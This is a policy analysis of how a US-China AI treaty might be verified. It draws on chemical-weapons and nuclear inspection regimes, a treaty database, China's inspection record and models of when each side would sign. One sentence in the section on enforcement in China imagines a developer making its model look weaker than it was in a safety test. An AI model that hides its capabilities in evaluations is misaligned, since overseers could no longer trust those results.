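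Inspectors rarely take samples. The OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), so most visits rely on records, conversation and observation. These methods work best on a company that has declared its plant honestly, and they cannot find a plant that a government has not declared.

### Syria's false declaration

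By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* puts the total at 72,304 tonnes. Much of it belonged to the United States and Russia, so two great powers accepted international inspectors at military sites as well as in industry.

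Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad kept some weapons and continued to use them (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). From 2014, inspectors recorded 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and by March 2026 they had resolved seven.

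Inspectors could not find Syria's missing chemical weapons while Assad ruled. A team formed in 2018 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks could not enter the country until February 2025, two months after he fell. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions. They verified the destruction of 42 of them in August, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. More than 100 other places may have played some part in the programme.

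Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 suspicious cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them in place. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

### Why no country has demanded a challenge inspection

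Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member name any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead require its council to agree unanimously before a challenge inspection could start.

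The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country, and let it inside within 108 hours. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Once they are inside, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings. These delays are acceptable at a chemical plant, where traces can survive cleaning, but the operator of a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run before the inspectors got inside.

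No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. One reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, offers another explanation, which is that states do not demand these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron.

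Syria partly fits this explanation. Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection alone, because that takes 31 votes. But it could veto Security Council action against Assad, so other governments had less to gain by accusing him. Inspectors would also have had to cross a war zone.

Members also have milder options, such as the request Benin, Chad and Mauritania made under the treaty in 2025 for Sudan to explain reports of chemical attacks. The two governments most able to demand an inspection of a rival's territory may also worry about the precedent. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives members no such right. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

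The OPCW has no authority to begin such an investigation on its own. An AI agency with the same rules could suspect a data centre for years but be unable to investigate, while each member waited for another to make the accusation.

### An inspectorate without enough money

The OPCW also depends on its members' payments. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year, Koblentz told Reuters (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

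The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December while the organization revised its plans for 2027. The pause was to include visits to Syria, where inspectors had just begun to find what Assad had hidden. A great power can therefore weaken an inspectorate without leaving the treaty or refusing inspections.

### What 99 inspection arrangements have in common

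The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, has built a database of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, which allows wider comparisons. A working group under the peace researcher Magnus Öberg released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The database records each arrangement for checking compliance separately, including who inspects, what triggers a visit and how much the inspectors may see. It contains 99 such arrangements, dating from 1959 to 2015.

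In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day online event at which small teams of researchers, students and practitioners applied the data to AI. The centre's *AMC Data* lists more than 20 teams. Their results are useful first looks at the data, but the teams had little time to test them.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that the number of parties to a treaty is the best predictor of who inspects. Under treaties with two parties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 arrangements (95 percent). Under treaties with more parties, they inspect each other in 53 percent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty, such as the OPCW, inspects in 26 percent, and an existing outside body inspects in the other 21 percent.

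Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent here for an international AI inspectorate. Hundreds of countries could not easily inspect one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International bodies also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for example, uses cameras and seals, and it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the 99 arrangements to 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues count 31.

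The precedent is weaker than it seems because, even in treaties with many parties, states do slightly more than half of the inspecting themselves. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the data suggest that the inspectors would be American and Chinese. A two-party deal would also have better precedents for satellite monitoring. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment.

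Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter inspections. They scored each treaty from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, the depth of access and whether visits happen automatically. START I scored 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. They think the US-Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks.

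The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a counterexample from their own list. It scored 48.82, although international inspectors examined only Iran's programme and not those of the powers that negotiated with it. The ranking also calls for caution, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers visit any station on the continent at any time.

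The teams used the same data but gave different advice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new agency, organised like the OPCW, that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. For the monitoring, they draw on the organisation set up under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, whose monitoring network has 337 facilities. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection by the agency, so no state would have to accuse another. Chennery and colleagues would start with each government overseeing its own laboratories and build an international body later. Wan and colleagues expect reporting rules to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data. The data cannot settle this disagreement because none of the treaties they cover has used automatic triggers for AI or anything like it.

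A larger problem is that the database contains only agreements that governments concluded. It leaves out the 2001 biological protocol and other talks that failed over inspection, so it can show what kind of inspectors states choose once they accept inspection, but not how often they refuse it. Even among concluded agreements, 40 percent of the regulated weapons have no oversight, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Many of the 61 two-party arrangements also come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they are closer to repeated observations of one relationship than to independent cases.

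### What an AI company would have to show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemicals because sarin has no civilian use and AI chips have many. The contrast is fair for sarin, but most OPCW industry visits are to plants that make legal products. Inspectors there have the narrow task of checking whether the plant is making a listed chemical. A compute threshold would give AI inspectors a similarly narrow task, checking whether any training run exceeded the limit.

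To answer it, a company would have to declare its chips and show that its recorded jobs accounted for all their working time, much as the ink maker accounts for its thiodiglycol. Running at a realistic speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the records left 10 percent of that unexplained, the gap could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. With 100,000 chips, a gap of 1 percent would be enough.

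| What the company would show | What it could keep covered | What inspectors would still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The number and type of chips | The contents of the machines | The size of the site and some of its suppliers |
| Records of how long each job ran and on how many chips | Code, data and customers' names | When the company trains and how busy it is |
| Proof that the records are true | Model weights, if the checking equipment works as intended | Some details of how the company connects its chips |
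| Safety test results, if the treaty requires them | The wording of dangerous test questions | What an unreleased model can do |

Managed access could therefore protect the most valuable secrets if a treaty only limited compute. It would protect much less if the treaty also restricted research, because inspectors cannot judge whether a training method is new without learning something about it.

Samples taken in Syria in 2025 still contained traces of chemical warfare agents months after Assad's fall. A finished AI training run leaves no such residue in the chips, so inspectors who arrive late must rely on records that the operator may have altered. The monitoring tools described earlier are therefore meant to record the work as it happens.

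The inspectorate would also have to protect the secrets it learned. In the five months to March 2026 the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, and an agency with records from the leading AI laboratories would be a more valuable target. Staff might also take secrets with them when they left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. OPCW inspectors must also leave after seven years. Any leading laboratory would have reason to hire an AI inspector who had toured all the others, so companies would probably demand limits on where inspectors could work next.

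## China's record with inspectors

China admits international inspectors to its chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, and it hosts stations that monitor for nuclear tests. It has never given foreign inspectors the right to count its nuclear warheads, as the United States and Russia did for each other. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) calls some of China's arms control policies "ambivalent". The implications of this record for data centres depend on why Beijing agreed to inspections in some cases and refused them in others.

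### Nuclear sites from a list

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. The five recognised nuclear powers, including China, only volunteer some civilian sites. Under its voluntary agreement, in force since 1989, China lists facilities and can change the list, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. One is an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges, where inspectors measure the uranium and compare it with the plant's records. Inspectors have no right to enter weapons sites.

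In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. In most countries, the protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for secret nuclear work. China's version consists mainly of reporting duties, such as telling the IAEA about nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. This helps the IAEA find hidden programmes elsewhere but does little to expose China's own.

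China is not known to have lost a military secret under either agreement, and their terms make such a loss unlikely. China has also stopped sharing information when it became more sensitive. It used to publish a voluntary annual figure for its civilian plutonium, but stopped in the late 2010s, while it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could also supply a weapons programme.

### Chemical plants and a searched ship

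China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997. International inspectors visit its chemical industry under the same rules as other members', and they have confirmed that China destroyed or converted its former chemical weapons factories. The visits pose some risk to commercial secrets, which managed access reduces, but inspecting a pesticide plant reveals little about missiles. China also benefits from the convention because it obliges Japan to destroy, under international supervision, the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions that Japan's army left in China in 1945.

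China has been much warier of inspections that begin with another country's accusation. In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, Saudi and Chinese officials searched the ship in a Saudi port with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologise. When negotiations on a nuclear test ban began a few months later, Chinese diplomats had a recent example of American intelligence leading to a search of an innocent ship.

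### What China wanted from the test ban

China did not want those negotiations to produce a treaty before 1996 because it wished to go on testing, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. China conducted about 45 nuclear tests in all, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It held its last declared test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

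Inspections were one of two issues on which China held out longest in negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a 1998 paper from Stanford University. China feared that other countries would abuse them. Part of the argument was over what evidence could justify an inspection. The treaty has a network of monitoring stations that provides data to every member, but the United States also wanted to use its national technical means, such as satellites, which China could not match in the 1990s. If a country could use its own intelligence to trigger an inspection, the countries with the best intelligence would make most of the accusations.

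China lost much of that argument. Under the final text, a member can support an inspection request with data from the network, technical information it has lawfully gathered itself, or both. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, reports that China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained after the treaty's adoption that it gave the two kinds of evidence equal weight. He was also unhappy with the procedure for approving inspections.

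However, China had won a concession on that procedure. It wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 members, to approve each inspection, while the United States favoured a simple majority of 26. They settled on 30, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. Blocking a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is harder, because 31 of 41 members must vote to stop it.

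Under the nuclear test ban treaty, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but the host could keep them out of sensitive places covering up to 50 square kilometres. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the purpose of a visit narrowly, as finding out whether a nuclear test took place. Inspectors have never used the procedure on a suspected test, because the treaty is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and neither China nor the United States has done so.

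Ten of the treaty's monitoring stations are already operating in China, according to the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. They record tremors, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles. Chinese staff run them, so they bring few foreigners into the country, and none of them is at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang. Their data could reveal a secret test but almost nothing about warhead designs or missile bases.

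Even getting China's monitoring stations certified took a long time. About ten years after the treaty opened for signature, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that work on the facilities was "progressing smoothly", but the CTBTO did not certify a Chinese station until 2016. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported the certification of a station in Kunming and a ceremony for two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai, during an October 2025 visit by the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd.

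### Why a weaker power wants to stay hidden

*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022) reviews public sources on China's mainstream thinking and general practice. Tong Zhao is a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Public sources are good evidence of the arguments Chinese experts and officials are willing to make openly, but weaker evidence of what the armed forces, which would have to admit inspectors, say in private.

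Fear of spying and fear of one-sided exposure both shaped China's position on the test ban. Its nuclear forces add a further reason for secrecy, which is that a small arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. Suppose a country has W warheads, its rival can locate a share f of them, and the rival would destroy a share k of those it located. The number that survive is

W(1 − fk).

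If a country has 600 warheads, and a rival can locate 80% of them (f = 0.8) and destroy 90% of those it locates (k = 0.9), 168 survive. If the rival learned every warhead's location from inspections, f would rise to 1 and only 60 would survive. For a country with 5,000 warheads, the same change would cut the survivors from 1,400 to 500. The proportional loss is the same, but 500 warheads could still devastate any attacker, while a good missile defence might stop many of the 60. These numbers are illustrative and treat every warhead as a separate target, but they help explain why China worries about Golden Dome, the missile defence system Trump announced in 2025.

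*How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, from the US-based Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that detailed openness was never likely in the policy paper Beijing published in November 2025, its first on arms control since 2005. It also argues that such openness would not necessarily have been a good sign, because a China that stopped hiding its arsenal might also be moving away from a defensive strategy.

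Secrecy protects a growing arsenal just as well as a defensive one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which China has. According to an estimate in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026), China's arsenal grew from 600 to 620 warheads in a year. The Pentagon thinks it could exceed 1,000 by 2030.

A larger arsenal should make openness less dangerous for China. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that China's outlook as a nuclear power may be changing, especially on measures to reduce nuclear risks, but does not expect a breakthrough soon. Rough parity alone was not enough to get the Soviet Union to agree to inspections, and it may not be enough for China.

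### Refusing to talk about numbers

Trump tried to bring China into nuclear talks with Russia during his first term, and China refused. In July 2020 its senior arms control official, Fu Cong, said China would gladly join if the United States first came down to China's level. Its position has hardly changed since. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), repeats Beijing's view that asking it to join three-way disarmament talks now is unfair, unreasonable and unworkable, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

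When Trump raised three-way talks again in September 2026, Xi gave no sign that he would join. An American official quoted in *САЩ и Китай обсъждат взаимни инспекции на ядрени обекти?*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNN report, said China routinely points to the larger American and Russian arsenals to avoid limits until it has caught up with the United States. Chinese officials say the same comparison makes limits unfair. China would refuse today under either explanation, and only a continued refusal as it approaches parity would distinguish them.

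China has also broken off talks for reasons unrelated to inspection. American and Chinese officials held rare consultations on arms control in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi still joined Biden in the statement on human control over nuclear weapons, a promise that required no access or follow-up.

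China is more welcoming toward verification in general. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports discussing a group of technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, within the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and says such work would help build trust. It also calls the subject "notably complex and sensitive" and wants the group to work by consensus. Supporting research there commits China to very little, because a single member can block consensus and the Conference has not produced a treaty since the test ban.

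### The tremor of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking its word on nuclear testing. On 22 June 2020, a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. According to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*, another American official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large cavern, a technique called "decoupling".

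China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Independent specialists were unconvinced either way. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and he thought a natural event was still possible. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine the cause from these data alone.

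A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists have used the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT. Experts often estimate that decoupling can mask a blast by a factor of at most about 70, which would allow a real yield of nearly 400 tons. Both figures are rough because the formula was derived from much larger blasts, but they imply that the same tremor could have come from a small earthquake, a tiny explosion or a well-hidden test of some military value. The monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

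An inspection soon afterwards might have shown whether there was a nuclear test, since a nuclear explosion can leak radioactive gases, which decay within weeks or months. By the time Washington published its charge, more than five years later, inspectors would probably have had to drill for traces, and the treaty that would allow them to do so was not in force. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* notes that countries which have signed but not ratified a treaty are still expected not to defeat its purpose, but that expectation doesn't give anyone a right to visit Lop Nur.

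The charge is therefore weak evidence about whether China cheats, but better evidence of what happens when a monitoring system can raise a suspicion and cannot resolve it. Washington can keep repeating the accusation and Beijing can keep denying it without either producing more proof. Before this year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, proposed that the nuclear powers consult each other and take confidence-building measures at their former test sites, partly to clarify such allegations. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warned in May that pressing China too hard on the charge could end the leaders' talks early.

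### An offer of visits

The two governments discussed the charge in private. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September report in the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration had been "quietly holding talks" with China about its arsenal. The meetings took place on the margins of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant. American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check for tests, and advance notice of missile launches.

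To give notice of a launch, China would have to share a few facts, such as the type of missile, its direction and when it might fly. Sensors could reveal much more, depending on their location. Near Lop Nur, they could detect blasts too small for the existing network to pick up. The United States is also trying to improve detection without anyone's permission. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

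CNN published a more surprising report on 6 October. US and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China had suggested first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The sites discussed included the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and their Chinese equivalents. Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the exchange.

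The claim that China made the first move rests on one unnamed source. Guancha reported that Reuters could not confirm CNN's account and that Beijing had not commented. Guancha presented the idea as a way to build trust, separate from any limit on weapons. It also said that in March China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries to "816", a retired nuclear complex in Chongqing. The complex was already a tourist attraction, so the tour revealed nothing new.

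Some American officials suspect that Beijing only wanted a good atmosphere before the next summits, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary, *Mișcare surprinzătoare între SUA și China*. Paul Dean, a former American arms control official, told CNN that the visits would be an extremely valuable confidence-building measure, but advised Washington to enter any discussion aware of the risks.

Such visits have a precedent. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material and on arms control technology. The American side ended the cooperation for fear of espionage after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Any Chinese delegation visiting a national laboratory today would raise the same fear.

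A visit also differs from an inspection because the host chooses which rooms the guests see and doesn't have to answer their questions. The Shenzhen summit in November publicly produced even less. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) records that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention visits. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the leaders set no deadline or format for talks. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but China still demanded that the other two cut their nuclear arsenals first.

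### Fair terms or little to hide

One explanation of this record is that China accepts inspection when the arrangement is multilateral, binds everyone equally and leaves its core forces alone. A more suspicious explanation is that China accepts inspection only where it has little to hide. It is hard to tell which is right, because China's core forces are also what it most wants to hide.

| Case | What China did | Fair terms | Little to hide |
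|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | Accepted at sites it listed | Partly fits: the rules favour the nuclear powers | Fits |
| Chemical inspections | Accepted | Fits | Fits for military secrets, less well for commercial ones |
| Test ban | Signed, hosts stations, has not ratified | Fits | Fits the stations, less well the inspections it signed up to |
| Limits on nuclear weapons | Refused | Fits | Fits |
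| Visits to nuclear laboratories | Reportedly suggested them | Fits poorly: two countries, close to core forces | Depends on what the visitors would see |

China's 1997 treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan is better evidence for choosing between the explanations. It limits troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and lets each side send inspectors to check the other's forces. Border garrisons have military secrets, so China had something to lose by opening them to inspectors. But the limits applied to both sides, neither side had a large military advantage along the border, and the treaty did not cover China's nuclear forces.

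This supports the explanation based on fair terms, though that explanation needs a correction. The treaty has five members but works as an arrangement between two sides, China and its former Soviet neighbours, so equal obligations seem to matter more to Beijing than a large membership or a neutral agency. However, one agreement from a period of improving relations is weak evidence, and by 1997 China had much less reason to fear a Russian invasion than to fear American surveillance.

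### What each explanation predicts for AI

If China's main concern is fair terms, it could accept inspectors in large civilian data centres, provided that Chinese inspectors could enter American ones under the same conditions. It would resist letting American intelligence trigger a visit, and it would want military computing left out. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues already meets some of these wishes, since China could veto any challenge inspection. A broad military exemption would be harder to accommodate because it would leave a loophole.

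If China accepts inspection only where it has little to hide, its willingness to sign an AI agreement depends on what inspectors would learn. Satellites can already see its largest data centres, and many Chinese companies release their models as open weights, so monitoring in those areas would reveal relatively little new information. A chip register would reveal more, including how many advanced chips China has, how well its own chip factories are doing and perhaps which American chips were smuggled in. Washington could use all of this to tighten its export controls.

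China's position in AI is also better than its nuclear position was in the 1990s. It is close behind the United States, and a small gap makes equal limits easier to accept. But the small gap also gives China a reason to delay, because a few more months of training might close it. China delayed in this way with the test ban, finishing its last tests before it signed. AI development has no obvious last test, because each model helps to build the next, so a government waiting for the right moment to stop might never find one.

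A mutual chip register covering only civilian sites would be a useful trial. China could join without revealing military secrets, and American companies would have to disclose as much as Chinese ones. If Beijing refused even that, its complaint about unfair terms would be much less convincing.

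## The arguments over whether Beijing and Washington would sign

Most analysts who follow the talks doubt that either government will soon sign limits that foreigners can inspect. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, calls a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on AI's worst risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think neither country is ready to slow down. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a year or two of talks that will not end in a single arms control treaty. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, people who have negotiated with China expect much less from Beijing than AI safety researchers do.

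Writers disagree about what stands in the way of an agreement. Better technology or a different president would remove some of the obstacles they describe but not others. Few give odds, though one pair of sceptics puts the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

### Whether anyone can count and cap AI

That estimate comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and limiting their number, but AI is a general industrial capability. The same model can produce legal documents, phishing emails and protein designs in one day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. In their view, countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity,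 none of which suits inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

The example is a good reason to doubt any agreement that forbids particular uses of a finished model. It is a weaker argument against a compute threshold, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity whatever the model is for. They would have far more trouble tracking model weights, which an employee can copy onto a disk, and engineers, who can change jobs.

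Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also depends on tracking chips. They want Washington to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and to extend the controls to chips already sold. Washington would then need to know who holds the chips and who is using them, which is much of the information a treaty inspector would want.

They admit that today's controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the same leaks are also evidence against denial. Denial can still be useful if it only slows China down, but a single undetected project could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

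A trial could settle part of this dispute. American and Chinese engineers could try to account for every chip in one data centre while another team tried to hide some. If the engineers failed, that would strongly support Dodge and Hochberg, though finding every chip would not prove that inspectors could find a secret site.

### Whether Beijing would enforce a limit at home

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that the side that cheats would keep learning from the forbidden work while the honest side's experts lost practice. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance during the Cold War.

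These precedents show different weaknesses. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did nothing, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves point out, so better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons under a treaty without inspectors, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a treaty that provided for inspections. A government that expects cheating therefore has a reason to demand inspectors and to decide in advance how it will respond to a violation.

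Treaty proposals may also be wrong about how China's party-state regulates. Requiring each government to enforce a limit assumes that its regulators can say no to a powerful company. Chinese regulators answer to political leaders, who may care more about growth or military progress. When China created an electricity regulator in the early 2000s, for example, the state planning agency kept control of prices, and the government dissolved the regulator a decade later. An AI limit could fail gradually, with officials overlooking one underreported training run, then a safety test in which a developer made its model look weaker than it was, until a leading laboratory was far past the limit.

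It is also unclear who would enforce an agreement. The Asia Society lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the army, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The United States has a similar problem. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it.

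On the other hand, a centralised state can act quickly when its leaders want something. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and most of a huge computing industry shut down or left within months. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was still taking place in China in early 2022. Illegal AI training should be easier to find than illegal mining, because AI companies prefer to train on many chips in one place, while miners can scatter their machines. Still, the ban suggests that even if Beijing sincerely tried to enforce a limit on training, it could stop most violations and miss a sizeable share.

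### Who gains from a pause

Dodge and Hochberg say that China is behind in both models and hardware, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They therefore think Beijing strongly favors AI arms control. As evidence, they cite the plan Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025, which proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, shared technology and common rules. That plan might help China catch up, but it did not cap anyone's training.

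Beijing has been much less receptive to actual limits. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown, and Chinese state media denounced the idea as a ploy to delay China's AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. He had also advocated blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so the suspicion had some basis. Beijing also resists limits on nuclear warheads because its arsenal is smaller, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports.

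A deal that sets a ceiling neither country has reached lets the country that is behind catch up, while a freeze preserves the gap. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

By one estimate, China has a seventh of America's computing power. If a treaty capped both countries at China's present level, the United States would have to switch off about 86 percent of its capacity and China none. If both halved their capacity, the United States would still have seven times as much. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on each training run that would be the same for both countries, but the United States could still carry out about seven permitted runs for every Chinese one. The Washington Naval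 Treaty dealt with the same problem by allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons. Japan came to resent this and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

A government's willingness to sign also depends on its chances in the race. Suppose that, with probability d, the race ends in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The leader wins with probability q, and a deal is worth s to each country. The leader does at least as well by signing if

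s ≥ (1 − d)q,

and the follower does if

s ≥ (1 − d)(1 − q).

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the leader signs only if q, its chance of winning, is at most 0.625. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning values the race at 0.72, more than the 0.5 it would get from signing, so it refuses. But if d rises to 0.5, even a leader certain to win loses nothing by signing.

If the terms instead preserve the lead, so that the deal is worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, and d is again 0.2, the leader signs as long as q is no higher than 0.875. The follower signs only if its own chance of winning is 0.375 or less. Equal terms therefore suit a narrow lead and unequal terms a wide one. Overconfidence can rule out both kinds of deal. If each government gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, each values the race at 0.56 and turns down an equal deal. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate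 why a narrow lead makes a deal possible without making it likely.

The size of America's lead over China in AI is hard to judge. China is far behind in computing power, but Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the Geneva talks in 2024, says its companies are only a few months behind America's. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he suggests that Beijing might see American worries about safety as an opportunity for Chinese companies to sell their models around the world while the United States struggles with those worries. A government that thinks this way would like America to slow down but see no need to do so itself.

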